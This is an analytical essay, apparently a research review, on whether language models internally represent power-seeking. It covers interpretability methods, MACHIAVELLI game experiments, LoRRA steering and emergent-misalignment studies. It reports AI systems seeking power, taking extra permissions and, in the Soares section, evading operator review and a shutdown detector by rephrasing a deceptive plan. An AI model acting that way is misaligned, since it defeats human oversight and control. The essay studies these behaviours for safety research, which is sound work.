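The chess program shows only that a planner can seek power without a distinct internal representation of power-seeking. Engineers wrote it by hand and included only what it needed to play chess. A language model learns from a vast amount of writing about ambitious people, so it may well represent things that a minimal planner doesn't need.

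Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team writing in a personal capacity, applied the argument to neural networks in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). Smith names Dennett as a key influence on the essay. It criticizes the assumption that everything a network does can be broken down into features, each a direction with a specific function. Smith later said this view had been extremely widespread and influential among interpretability researchers. It is close to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that all of a network's features are linear.

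Smith accepts that considerable evidence supports the weak form, but argues that finding many linear representations does little to confirm the strong one. If so, Claude 3 Sonnet could have features for coups, betrayal and world domination without having one for its own tendency to seek power. That tendency could instead lie in how the network combines its features, just as the program's tendency to move its queen early lay in how it ordered its search.

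In a comment on the essay, Smith also distinguishes whether features are linear from whether people can understand them. A network could have understandable features in a more complicated format than a direction, or linear features that people can't understand. A search for a power-seeking direction could fail for either reason, or because no such representation exists. The planning view therefore needs positive evidence beyond a failed search.

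### Evading oversight without a deceptive thought

Nate Soares makes the parallel argument for deception in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He tells a story about how an AI system might come to evade its operators even though its developers have trained it to shut down any line of thought that looks deceptive.

The system designs biology experiments and sends its instructions to a laboratory run by people. It notices that very long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because the operators read long instructions carefully and often discard them. The system doesn't remember those cases, and it can't think about operator review because such thoughts trigger the shutdown mechanism. It extrapolates from the delays it remembers and concludes that the next batch might lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

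Part of the system starts to investigate and keeps stalling, so a monitoring process tries a technique that has worked on other problems. It translates the situation into an abstract graph, with nodes for the operators and weights for how carefully each one checks. Searching the graph produces a plan to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen smaller requests first. The plan gets the instructions past the operators, and the shutdown mechanism does not react because it has never applied to graphs. Extending it to graphs might damage the system's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

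Soares concludes that deceptiveness is "not a simple property of thoughts". It is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would serve the system's goals, and a general problem-solver is good at finding and using such facts. The argument applies almost unchanged to power. If administrator access would help with a task, a system that is good at finding what helps will tend to find it, possibly through steps that individually have nothing to do with power.

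The story is invented, and Soares calls its details implausible. It also supports a narrower claim than the planning view makes. The graph represents the operators and how carefully they check, so a researcher who knew how to read it could see the plan. The story illustrates how a detector that works on one form of a thought can miss another form of it, but the system still has something inside to detect.

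Soares says developers could avoid this either by arranging things so that deceiving the operators would not help the system, or by ensuring that it never combines its abilities in the harmful way. He thinks the second option would take a much deeper understanding of the system than penalising deception in training. For power-seeking, the first option would mean changing the model's goals or circumstances so that extra power has no use, which does not require finding a power-seeking direction.

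### A general representation of preference

A variant of the planning view does give researchers something to locate in the model, a representation of how much it prefers one outcome to another. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests whether a consistent utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a single number, can account for the choices language models make across many scenarios. It finds that more capable models have more coherent preferences. It also reports that linear probes can predict these utilities from a model's activations, and that the predictions are more accurate in larger models.

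If that is right, a model could seek power because some outcomes that involve power have high utility. Suppose a model's utility is 10 for finishing a research project and 0 for not finishing it. It has a 50% chance of finishing without control of the budget and an 80% chance with control. Having control is then worth 8 and lacking it is worth 5, so the model should prefer to have control. If a colleague guarantees that the project will be finished, both situations are worth 10 and the preference disappears.

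A direction for utility would correctly predict that the model was about to take the budget. It would also predict that the model was about to correct a spelling mistake, if the model preferred the corrected version. Steering along this direction might change how often the model takes power, but it would do so by changing the model's choices in general.

The variant leaves open whether a model values power only as a means. A utility function can also give weight to power itself, and a model with such a function would still assign utility to the budget after the colleague's guarantee. That result would be closer to the separate-representation view, especially if the extra weight had its own direction. A researcher cannot distinguish the two cases from the utilities of individual outcomes alone, and has to change how useful the power is and see whether its utility changes too.

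### Planning inside networks

All of this assumes that language models plan at least some of the time. The most detailed evidence of planning inside neural networks comes from games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studies the network in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program, without the search procedure that normally runs on top of it. The network is a transformer, like most language models, but it computes a vector for each square of the board instead of for each token.

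Jenner and colleagues found that activations on the squares of certain future moves were unusually important for the network's choice of next move. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. In positions where the network found a single best line of play, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

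*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) reports planning in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin the level with one bad push. The agent was "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no built-in way to simulate the game. Using probes, the researchers could still read from its activations where it would move and which way it would push the boxes. When they altered these activations to represent a different plan, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly.

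The evidence in language models covers shorter plans. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Features for possible rhyming words were often active before the model began the second line. In one poem the planned word was "rabbit", and when the researchers suppressed the feature for that word, the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

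Choosing a rhyme a line ahead is far simpler than working out that control of a budget would help with next month's project. Chess and Sokoban have fixed rules and a clear objective, and the networks that play them were trained only on those games. Language models can represent an outcome they are working toward, but these experiments do not establish that their activations compute the long-term usefulness of power. Much of their planning may happen in the text they write before acting, in which case the activations at any moment need only support the next step.

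The probes and features in these studies picked out the contents of particular plans, such as a square, a push or a word. If language models plan in the same way when they gain control of something, researchers should expect to find representations of specific things, such as a password or a budget. These representations would be readable and causally important, but they would change from one task to the next. This evidence slightly favours the planning view, although none of these researchers was looking for a general tendency to seek power.

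### Whether goals produce much power-seeking

The worked example gives a probability of 2/3 because it treats every assignment of values as equally likely. Developers train a model on particular tasks rather than choosing its goals at random, so the 2/3 does not estimate how often a language model will seek power. Gallow accepts as a fair concern that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than to have one of the countless other possible desires. Turner and colleagues similarly note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

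Gallow puts that concern aside and argues that the thesis is mostly false even for random goals. Part of the argument relies on the difference between having something and pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources on the way. Thorstad's description of instrumental convergence in *What power seeking theorems do not show* includes the same step, from finding power useful for one's goals to pursuing it.

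Gallow shows mathematically that, in a single decision between two acts with different expected consequences, an agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either act. This is consistent with the example with the doors, because the right door leads to a second decision. Gallow also describes a longer version in which an agent is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. Only one complete plan takes the first prize and all the others begin by waiting, so an agent with random goals is very likely to wait.

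Gallow agrees that random goals produce a bias towards choices that allow more choices later, but denies that this is a bias towards power or survival in any ordinary sense. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same decision again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random goals would be biased towards playing, even though this risks its life.

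Gallow finds two other biases, one towards acts that leave less to chance and one towards keeping one's present desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the second, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards gathering resources or improving one's abilities. Even where there is a bias, the favoured option may still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion favour round numbers, but very few will say exactly 500 million.

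These objections weaken Bostrom's prediction more than they weaken the planning view, which is about what causes power-seeking when it occurs. But if most goals give a model little reason to seek power, and a model often seeks it anyway, then on the planning view its particular goals and circumstances must explain why. Where they can't, a persona or a separate drive becomes the better explanation.

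### A stored habit of keeping options open

A planner may also come to represent something like power because planning takes a lot of computation. If every state offers ten actions, looking five steps ahead means considering 100,000 sequences. Preferring states with more options takes far less computation and often leads to the same choice. Many chess programs, for example, score a position higher when their own pieces have more legal moves. Training could give a language model a similar habit, and that habit might have its own direction in the model's activations.

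Cummins gives an example of the difference. Someone who knows only that an unplugged appliance won't start has to work out that the plug is worth checking, while a repair expert just checks it. In his terms, the expert has "proceduralized" the knowledge, and the two people make different kinds of mistakes. Similarly, a model might work out that a task requires administrator access, as the novice would, or collect permissions out of habit, as the expert would. If it acts out of habit, we should expect it to sometimes collect permissions that are no use.

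The habit need not appear in the activations either. Cummins distinguishes rules that a system stores in memory from instructions that it simply executes, and the system can use only the stored rules in its reasoning. A language model's parameters might make it favour open options without the model storing a rule for doing so. A researcher could then find the states that trigger the habit, such as a representation of available permissions, and the resulting choice, but no separate "keep options open" signal between them.

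A network could also explicitly compute how useful a state is. Turner and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that some states are valuable for many reward functions, and they note that vision networks reliably learn to detect edges, presumably because edges help with a range of tasks. Language models train on a great variety of tasks, and an estimate of a state's general usefulness would help with many of them. That estimate would closely match the definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals.

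Something can be useful in general without being useful for the task at hand. Administrator access, for example, is generally useful but does not help a model fix one typo in a document it can already edit. Any planner needs some estimate of usefulness for the task, so finding one in a model is consistent with the planning view. But if general usefulness has its own direction, and the model's choices follow that direction even when the power has no use, the separate-representation view is correct about that model. Planning would then explain how the representation arose in training but would no longer produce the behaviour.

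### Predictions on the five tests

The versions of the planning view make different predictions on the five tests for a distinct representation. A pure planner works out how useful power is in each new task. A planner with a habit has a stored preference for power or for keeping its options open. A model with a general preference representation has a direction for utility but none for power.

| Test | Pure planner | Planner with a stored habit | General preference representation |
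|---|---|---|---|
| It can be read off | Within one kind of task, by tracking the current subgoal | Yes, if the habit appears in the activations | Yes, but the reading is also high before any other favoured choice |
| It is separate from related traits | Subgoals can be free of cruelty, but they are not about power in general | Probably | No, it responds to whatever the model prefers |
| Changing it changes choices | Only by disrupting or replacing a particular plan | Yes | Yes, along with most other choices |
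| It works across settings | No | Yes, including where power has no use | Yes, but never specifically for power |
| Nothing remains after ablation | Power-seeking persists wherever power helps | The habit goes, but planned power-seeking persists | Power-seeking may stop, at the cost of goal-directed choice in general |

A planner with a stored habit looks much like a model with a separate representation of power-seeking, but the two views predict different results after ablation. In a hypothetical example, a model takes extra permissions in 70% of tasks where they help and 40% of tasks where they don't. If ablating a direction reduces these figures to 60% and 2%, the direction probably carried a habit, and planning accounts for most of the remaining permission-taking. Testing only the tasks where permissions don't help would make the ablation look almost completely successful.

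Ablating the concept of power could also mislead an experimenter. If a scenario describes an option in words such as "authority" and "control", a model without the concept may no longer understand what the option offers and may stop choosing it. The model could still run a command that gives it the same access, because it can predict what the command does without classifying the result as power.

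An experiment that doesn't alter the model's activations might distinguish the views better than any of these. The researcher keeps the scenario and the offer of power the same and changes only whether the power is useful, for example by adding that a colleague has already obtained the necessary approval. If power-seeking follows from planning alone, the model should mostly stop taking the power when it isn't useful. If the model has a stored habit or a separate drive, it should still take the power in a good share of cases, and it would be worth looking for a power-seeking direction in those cases.

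## What the experiments with text-based games found

Text-based games let researchers observe a model making thousands of choices between actions that bring different amounts of power. Alexander Pan and others released MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of 134 such games, in 2023. Later that year, Zou and colleagues used it to test whether changing a language model's internal representations changes how much power the model takes. The models' power scores fell by 5% to 6%. However, the prompts used to make this change asked for a character who was both moral and averse to power, so the result is weak evidence that power-seeking has a distinct representation.

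### How MACHIAVELLI measures power

A player of a MACHIAVELLI game reads a scene, picks an action from a list, and moves on to the scene that follows. Reaching certain goals earns points. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes, with labels for thirteen kinds of ethical violation (such as deception, stealing and killing) and for harm to other characters' well-being. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, explain that the labels also cover four sources of power:

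- physical energy, which is the physical impact of the player's actions
- money, which is their economic impact
- well-being, which is the player's influence on how well other characters fare
- social influence, which depends on how strongly the player affects other characters and how many of them

The power of one playthrough is the sum of these scores over all its scenes, c₁ to cₙ:

power = Σₜ [I_physical(cₜ) + I_money(cₜ) + I_well-being(cₜ) + I_social(cₜ)]

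Each I is the score for one source of power in one scene. The researchers average this total over several playthroughs and scale it so that an agent choosing actions at random scores 100. An agent that scores 150 accumulated 50% more power than random play would.

The labels describe the impact of the player's actions, so the score measures the power that a player uses more than the player's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For example, a general who keeps an army in reserve might score lower than a doctor who cures a village.

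The total also grows with the length of the playthrough, so a higher score can come from a longer game as well as from a stronger tendency to seek power. A player who gains 2 units of power per scene has 80 after 40 scenes and 120 after 60. Mujtaba and colleagues mention that loops between scenes make some playthroughs longer than others.

### Agents that learned only to score points

Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate agent on each of ten test games using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. The reward was game points and did not depend on power. Each agent was a small network that estimated how many points each available action would eventually bring. The agents collected 29.7% of the available points, compared with 12.0% for random play. They scored 163.7 for power, 162.1 for ethical violations and 176.6 for harm to other characters,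 all on the same scale.

An agent can get a high power score without any reward for power, which fits the planning view. But scores varied widely between games. For each source of power, the standard deviation across games was between 144 and 193, so a few games probably account for much of the excess in the averages.

Most of the extra power was also unnecessary for scoring well. Mujtaba and colleagues trained a second set of agents with an "artificial conscience", a method from the original benchmark paper that penalises actions a classifier predicts to be harmful or power-seeking. These agents kept 93% of the points, while their power score fell to 106.3, eliminating about 90% of the excess over random play.

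If the first agents had needed power to win, we would expect them to have lost more points under the penalty. Perhaps several routes through a game bring similar numbers of points, and the agents had no reason to avoid the routes with more power. Power would then be a side effect of collecting points rather than a means to it, and a high power score wouldn't show power-seeking as any of the three views describes it.

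Mujtaba and colleagues told LLaMA 2 7B, an open model from Meta, to pick the actions that would complete the most achievements and earn the most points. It collected 12.8% of the points and scored 101.0 for power, both about the same as random play. Zou and colleagues used chat models from the same family, so their experiments began with very little power-seeking to remove.

### Reading power from activations

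Before turning to the games, Zou and colleagues looked for a direction that represents the concept of power. They used ranked scenarios from the MACHIAVELLI paper. These build on a classification of power that the psychologist John French published in 1959, which includes legitimate power, which comes from holding a recognised position, and referent power, which comes from being admired.

Zou and colleagues applied their usual method, principal component analysis of the differences between paired activations. They scaled each difference to length 1 before the analysis, and afterwards used the labels to decide which end of the direction means more power. They found that pairs with larger gaps in power produced directions that generalised better.

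The order of the scenarios within each pair matters because principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average of the data. If the more powerful scenario always comes first and every difference is close to (0.6, 0.8), the average is also close to (0.6, 0.8), and subtracting it removes the direction the researchers are looking for. If half the pairs are in the opposite order, half the differences are close to (0.6, 0.8) and half are close to (−0.6, −0.8). Their average is then about zero, and they still vary mainly along that direction after it is subtracted.

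The direction for power was 72.5% accurate, the lowest of the five concepts that Zou and colleagues list. Utility reached 81.0%, morality 85.0%, risk 90.7% and probability 92.6%. If the task was to pick the more powerful of two scenarios, guessing would be right half the time, so 72.5% is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect accuracy.

Each concept had its own dataset, so the model does not necessarily represent power less clearly than the other concepts. The power scenarios may be harder, since ranking by power depends partly on a judgement about goals. Or the model may represent military command and personal charm differently, so that no single direction covers both. Zou and colleagues ran a separate scan for each type of power, but their table of accuracies gives a single figure for all types.

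To find a direction for the tendency to seek power, the researchers changed the prompt, telling the model to pretend to be either "an ambitious, power-seeking" person or "a docile, power-aversive" one and to say what it wanted to do. The resulting direction could partly represent obedience, because the two characters differ in more than their interest in power. A docile person might accept high office if told to, and a stubborn person might refuse it.

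Zou and colleagues then displayed the readings token by token as Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open model, wrote its replies. The readings for power-seeking and immorality both rose when the model considered threatening children with a gun to get money. Such a threat is both coercive and cruel, so we would expect both readings to rise whether or not the model represents the two traits separately. A reply that was cruel but not a bid for power, or the reverse, would be a more useful example.

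The immorality reading also rose on the words "use the gun" in harmless replies. Zou and colleagues suggest that the phrase is strongly associated with immoral behaviour, and they acknowledge that the indicator may not reliably track intent, if the model has any. Their dishonesty indicator similarly reacted to a passage about how tempting it would be to lie, in a reply that went on to recommend telling the truth. Such readings may reflect what a reply is about rather than what the model is inclined to do.

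### Training a model to change its activations

For the games, Zou and colleagues used a method called low-rank representation adaptation, or LoRRA. It trains a model so that its activations on an ordinary prompt resemble those that a special prompt would have produced. To make a model seek more power, it works as follows:

1. Take an instruction and a reply from Alpaca, a general dataset for teaching models to follow instructions.
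2. Run three versions through the original model. One is the ordinary text, another adds a prompt to play a power-seeking character, and another adds a prompt to play a power-averse one. Call the activations at a given layer h, h⁺ and h⁻.
3. Subtract to get a contrast vector, c = h⁺ − h⁻.
4. Set a target, t = h + αc + βv, where v is an optional reading direction such as the one for power.
5. Train small additions to the model's weights so that its new activations h′ on the ordinary text approach the target. The quantity to minimise is ‖h′ − t‖, counted only over the tokens of the reply.

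Each addition is "low-rank", meaning that it is the product of two much smaller matrices. In the 7B model, each weight matrix that LoRRA modifies has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. The two smaller matrices are 4,096 × 8 and 8 × 4,096, and have only 65,536 numbers between them. Training lasts 40 to 80 steps. Afterwards, the researchers can merge the additions into the model, which then needs no special prompt or extra computation.

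Zou and colleagues set α to 5 and β to 0 in their honesty experiments, and they report using consistent settings for the games. Setting β to 0 removes the reading direction v from the target. If the games also used this value, the direction that detected power with 72.5% accuracy had no part in changing the model's choices. The contrast vector also differs from one input to the next, so the experiment tested whether training a model to reproduce the internal effects of a prompt would change how it plays, rather than testing any fixed direction.

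Zou and colleagues trained positive and negative versions of two chat models and ran them on the benchmark's 30 test games. The percentages compare each version with the same model without LoRRA.

| Model | Control | Power | Immorality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | None | 106.2 | 100.2 | 19.5 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | Positive | 108.0 (+1.7%) | 110.0 (+9.8%) | 16.8 (−13.8%) |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 7B | Negative | 100.0 (−5.8%) | 93.5 (−6.7%) | 19.4 (−0.5%) |
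| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | None | 105.4 | 96.6 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | Positive | 105.5 (+0.1%) | 97.6 (+1.0%) | 17.6 (−0.6%) |
| LLaMA-2-Chat 13B | Negative | 99.9 (−5.2%) | 92.4 (−4.3%) | 18.8 (+6.2%) |

The evidence that negative control lowers power and immorality is much better than the evidence that positive control raises them, though Zou and colleagues see a clear pattern in both directions. Their table has no error bars, but later work by Mujtaba and colleagues on ten of the games allows a rough estimate. When they applied moderate control to their agents, the scores for individual sources of power had standard deviations of 8 to 13 points across games. If total power varied by a similar amount in the earlier experiment, an average over 30 games would have a standard error of about 2 points. In that case, the falls of around 6 points are probably real, but the rises of 1.8 and 0.1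 points could easily be chance.

If Zou and colleagues used the benchmark's usual scale, on which random play scores 100 for both power and immorality, negative control lowered both models' power scores from slightly above the level of random play to almost exactly that level. The models had not started choosing at random, because their immorality fell well below 100 and their reward stayed about the same or rose. Negative control therefore made them more moral than a random player but no more averse to power.

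Positive control of the 7B model had a similarly uneven effect. Immorality rose by almost 10%, power rose by less than 2%, and reward fell by 14%. LoRRA appears to have affected that model's morality more than its power-seeking.

### A character who was both power-seeking and immoral

The prompts used to control the model help explain this. In them, Zou and colleagues told the model to pretend it was in a game, playing either a highly "power-seeking and immoral" character or a highly "power-aversive and moral" one. The contrast vector contains everything that distinguishes these characters, including any difference in how much they mind hurting people.

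Suppose that asking only for a power-averse character would lower the power score by x points and that asking only for a moral one would lower it by y. If the effects are additive, we can conclude from the experiment only that x + y is about 6. If x is 6 and y is 0, the model has some representation of power-seeking that LoRRA changed. But x could equally be 0, with the model gaining less power only because it was less willing to kill and steal.

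Two more versions of the prompt would have helped a lot, one asking for a power-seeking but moral character, such as an honest candidate for mayor, and one asking for a power-averse but immoral character, such as a petty thief who wants no responsibility. If power-seeking has a separate representation, the candidate should gain more power than the thief while committing fewer violations.

The prompts also make it hard to distinguish a trait from a role, because both they and the benchmark ask the model to play a character in a game. LoRRA may have taught the model to act as if someone had asked it to play a highly moral character. This training might not change how the model behaves as an office assistant with real permissions, when nobody has mentioned a character.

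A plain instruction can have some of the same effect. Mujtaba and colleagues gave LLaMA 2 7B a prompt that told it to be kind and follow moral rules, and not to be power-hungry or greedy. Compared with the prompt about scoring points, this lowered ethical violations by 6.4% and power by 1.6%. LoRRA lowered immorality in the 7B chat model by a similar proportion and power by more, but the comparison is rough because the two experiments used different sets of games. Zou and colleagues' table of game results doesn't include a model that received only the character prompt while playing, which would have been the natural comparison.

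### Separate controls for separate attributes

Mujtaba and colleagues avoided combining power with immorality by training a separate classifier for each attribute. They had one for each source of power, one for each of the ten most common ethical violations, and one for harm to well-being. Each classifier reads a scene and a possible action and estimates whether the attribute is present. Their method, test-time policy shaping, mixes these estimates with the choices of an agent that has already learned to score points:

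π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_attribute(a)

Here π(a) is the final probability of action a, P_agent comes from the agent, P_attribute comes from the classifier, and α sets the classifier's weight. For example, suppose an agent would seize a ship with probability 0.8 and negotiate with probability 0.2, and a classifier used to reduce social influence gives these actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. With α = 0.5, the agent seizes the ship with probability 0.45 and negotiates with probability 0.55.

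At α = 0.5, the average power score fell from 163.7 to 96.4, and the agents' share of the available points fell from 29.7% to 15.6%. Mujtaba and colleagues also used the classifiers to encourage each attribute instead of discouraging it. Comparing the two sets of results changes the interpretation of the fall in power.

| Weight on the classifier (α) | Power when discouraging it | Power when encouraging it | Difference |
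|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 163.7 | 163.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 103.1 | 108.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.4 | 98.9 | 111.1 | 12.2 |
| 0.6 | 94.8 | 112.8 | 18.0 |
| 0.8 | 89.9 | 112.9 | 23.0 |

Even agents that the classifiers pushed towards power ended far below the original score. With only 20% of the weight on a classifier, the agents lost about a third of their points, whether the classifier pushed them towards power or away from it. Most of the fall in power seems to have come from disrupting what the agents had learned about scoring points. The difference between the two columns is a better measure of what the classifiers contributed. It grows steadily with α, so the classifiers had some control over power.

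This control provides no evidence about how an agent represents power, because the classifiers are outside the agent and do not change its activations. A developer could use them to improve a system's score on the benchmark without removing any internal tendency to seek power.

The experiment suggests that power in these games consists of several distinct attributes. Mujtaba and colleagues included agents that used the true labels to minimise one attribute at a time. These agents reduced their score on the chosen source of power to between 31 and 64, depending on the source, but their total power still averaged 89.4. For example, an agent that gave up social influence could continue to accumulate money. A single direction for power-seeking would need to cover all four sources. If no direction does, the model's tendency to seek power might be several separate tendencies.

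Mujtaba and colleagues also found that, when they steered the agents, power was strongly correlated with killing, stealing, and physical and non-physical harm. This makes the LoRRA result even harder to interpret, since a model that only became less violent would probably also get a lower power score.

Deception and spying, by contrast, tended to rise when power, killing and harm fell. Mujtaba and colleagues think this reflects how the games are written, because a scene often offers a lie as the milder alternative to violence. If power-seeking and deceit came from a shared trait, we might expect them to increase together, but a game that makes players choose between them could hide the connection. Neither correlation is good evidence about what goes on inside a model, since both depend heavily on the games' plots.

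The classifiers caught 85% to 89% of the actions that involved a given source of power, but they also flagged many that didn't. Their published scores imply that only about 11% of the actions flagged for physical power involved it, rising to about 30% for money. Avoiding flagged actions therefore often meant avoiding harmless ones, which may explain some of the lost points.

### What the labels record

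The labels have a limitation that affects every result above. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested whether Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, could detect failures such as deception and power-seeking in other models. Four of its 44 test sets, with 1,100 items in total, use scenes from MACHIAVELLI. In each item, a small language model reads a scene and picks one of two actions. The item counts as a failure if the model picks the action labeled as having more of some consequence, such as power or harm.

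Guo and colleagues concluded that the labels in all four sets are flawed because they depend on consequences that the scene does not show. Suppose a player can open either a letter or a trunk, and the letter turns out to appoint the player governor of a province. A model that opens the letter is labeled power-seeking, even though it had no way of knowing what was inside and so did not choose the letter to gain power.

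The text usually indicates what will happen. Guo and colleagues measured Jev's performance by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure, so guessing scores 0.5. With one general question per item, Jev scored 0.73 for power and 0.88 for harm. More specific questions, such as asking about each action separately, raised the score for power to 0.83. In these scenes, harm to others therefore seems easier to foresee than gains in power. This might be another reason why LoRRA lowered immorality, but not power, below the level of random play, since a model can only avoid consequences that it can anticipate.

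These tests use pairs of actions rather than whole games. But the score for a whole game adds up labels of the same kind, so unforeseeable consequences probably affect it too. They should matter more for a language model reading the scene for the first time, as in Zou and colleagues' experiments, than for an agent that trains on one game for 50,000 steps and can learn what the letter leads to.

Surprises in the plot are unlikely to have produced the 6-point fall with LoRRA by themselves, because they affect a model with and without LoRRA. If anything, they would make a real change in the model's tendency look smaller than it was. But they do undermine the use of a single score as a measure of how much a model seeks power.

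Forced choices cause a similar problem. Mujtaba and colleagues note that in some scenes every available action involves an ethical violation, and that some games require a violation to progress. In some scenes, every action presumably also involves seeking power. Such scenes add to a model's score but provide no evidence about its propensity to seek power.

### How the evidence does on the five tests

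The game experiments give partial support on three of the five tests for a distinct representation.

The concept of power can be read from a model's internal representations, though with modest accuracy. Zou and colleagues show a few examples for the propensity to seek power, but these do not establish that a reading of it rises just before a model takes power in a game.

Negative control changes choices by more than chance would easily explain. But a direction would pass this test only if the researchers added a fixed vector during play and saw the same effect. Researchers can use a direction to read a concept accurately and still find that adding it has no such effect, as happened with the logistic-regression direction for utility.

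There is also some evidence that the effect transfers from one kind of text to another. LoRRA trained the models on ordinary instructions and replies, and their choices then changed in games that were not part of the training. However, the control prompts had already mentioned a game.

The evidence does not pass the test of separating power-seeking from related traits, because the prompts changed morality and power together. For the last test, Zou and colleagues ablated directions for utility but not for power. Even in their most successful attempt at control, the models gained as much power as random play does, so they still took a good deal of it.

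The results fit the shared-trait view at least as well as the separate-representation view. They are at most weak evidence against the planning view, which implies that removing useful power should make a model worse at its task. Power fell without any clear loss of reward, but the LLaMA-2-Chat models date from 2023 and began only 5% to 6% above random play on power. A model that had been gaining power in order to win might have lost many more points.

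## Whether power-seeking can be told apart from immorality, dominance and general misalignment

The game experiments could not separate power-seeking from immorality, because the prompts asked for both. An independent researcher tried to separate them by training a model on examples of power-seeking without open malice. The model scored higher for power-seeking than for misalignment. The researcher concluded that the two are distinct traits, but the scores only weakly support that conclusion.

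### A model trained on office politics

The researcher generated a dataset of 6,000 prompts and replies in which a Machiavellian character builds influence at work, and used a second language model to filter out examples that suggested openly malicious intent. The researcher then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, on this dataset, which means training the finished model a little further. The fine-tuning changed only two of the model's 64 layers.

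The tests used 50 to 100 prompts in each of five areas: organisational planning, control of an online gaming guild, oversight and shutdown, competition, and the allocation of scarce resources. A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 100 on two measures. Covert power-seeking meant strategies for gaining influence or control that need not be malicious, unethical or illegal. Overt misalignment meant openly malicious or unsafe intent. The original model scored low on both, while the fine-tuned model averaged 54.43 for power-seeking and 46.35 for misalignment.

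The 8-point gap means little, because the two scores come from different rubrics and a point on one may not equal a point on the other. A stricter rubric for power-seeking could reverse the gap without any change in the model. Which score is higher also depends on the area. Excluding resource allocation, the model averages 56.5 for power-seeking and 44.8 for misalignment. If the five areas count equally, it must have scored about 46 for power-seeking and 53 for misalignment on resource allocation.

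The rise in the misalignment score from a low level to 46 is more informative. If the two traits were separate, we would expect training on power-seeking without open malice to have little effect on malice, so the rise favours the shared-trait view, if anything. The judge may have caused some of the rise by giving manipulative replies higher scores on both scales. The researcher also read a sample of replies and found that many sought power without being unethical, which is the study's best evidence for two traits. The correlation between the two scores across individual replies would have been a better test than the averages.

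The researcher then tried to extract the trait as a direction. For the prompts about organisational planning, they subtracted the original model's average activations from the fine-tuned model's and added the difference to the original model. This did very little at strength 1, but power-seeking scores rose sharply at strengths 3 and 5.

At strength 5, many replies contained two voices. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model first described a society flourishing under a wise leader who listens to the people, then a leader who controls the public narrative and silences anyone who questions it. The researcher suggests that two patterns inside the model were competing, but says the effect could also come from how the model's words were sampled.

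Like the directions made from prompts, this direction may mix a desire for control with other things, such as a confident tone. The two voices also sound like one familiar character, the politician who hides ambition behind talk of public service. We would expect this more from a persona than from a simple preference for more power.

### The case for a shared trait

The case for a shared trait, like the case for a separate representation, starts with pretraining. Suppose a model has read about 100 characters who gain control of a company by withholding information from colleagues, and 80 of them also lie about their expenses. If the model is then fine-tuned to withhold information, on examples that never mention expenses, it will probably lie about expenses too if it plays this kind of character consistently. Strengthening a character the model already represents also probably takes a smaller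 change to its weights than building a new habit limited to withholding information.

If this is right, training or steering a model towards any one of the character's traits would tend to strengthen the others, including power-seeking. The traits need not be identical, as long as nothing inside the model controls power-seeking while leaving the others mostly unchanged.

The best evidence on this question is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and others introduced the term after they fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned much more broadly. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes similar results, including models that learned incorrect answers to trivia questions and went on to produce hate speech. It also cites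 2025 work by Miles Wang and others, who traced this generalisation to "bad persona" features. Narrow fine-tuning can activate these features, and misalignment then appears in reasoning with no explicit connection to the training data.

None of this establishes that power-seeking belongs to the bad persona. The researcher who trained the model on office politics used a definition of misalignment from Wang and others, which covers malice and illegal or unethical acts but generally leaves out power-seeking. If the shared-trait view is right, a model trained only on insecure code should also take more power when it has the chance. Researchers could test this directly.

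Psychologists have long debated a similar question about people. The personality traits narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (strategic manipulation and flexible morals) are together called the Dark Triad. According to research reviewed by Lulla and colleagues, the three share a "dark core", a disposition to pursue one's own interests while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. Each trait also has its own motives, such as the narcissist's concern with ego, so a person's score on one trait only partly predicts their scores on the other two. In Lulla and colleagues' own study of 318 people, the strongest link between the traits was affective dissonance, which means responding to other people's suffering with feelings such as pleasure.

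Lulla and colleagues then fine-tuned language models on the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits. As few as 36 items shifted the models' answers on other tests, including moral dilemmas. Whichever trait they trained, the models scored highest on Machiavellianism. The shared-trait view explains this more easily than the view that each trait has its own representation. If each trait did, training on narcissism should mostly produce narcissism.

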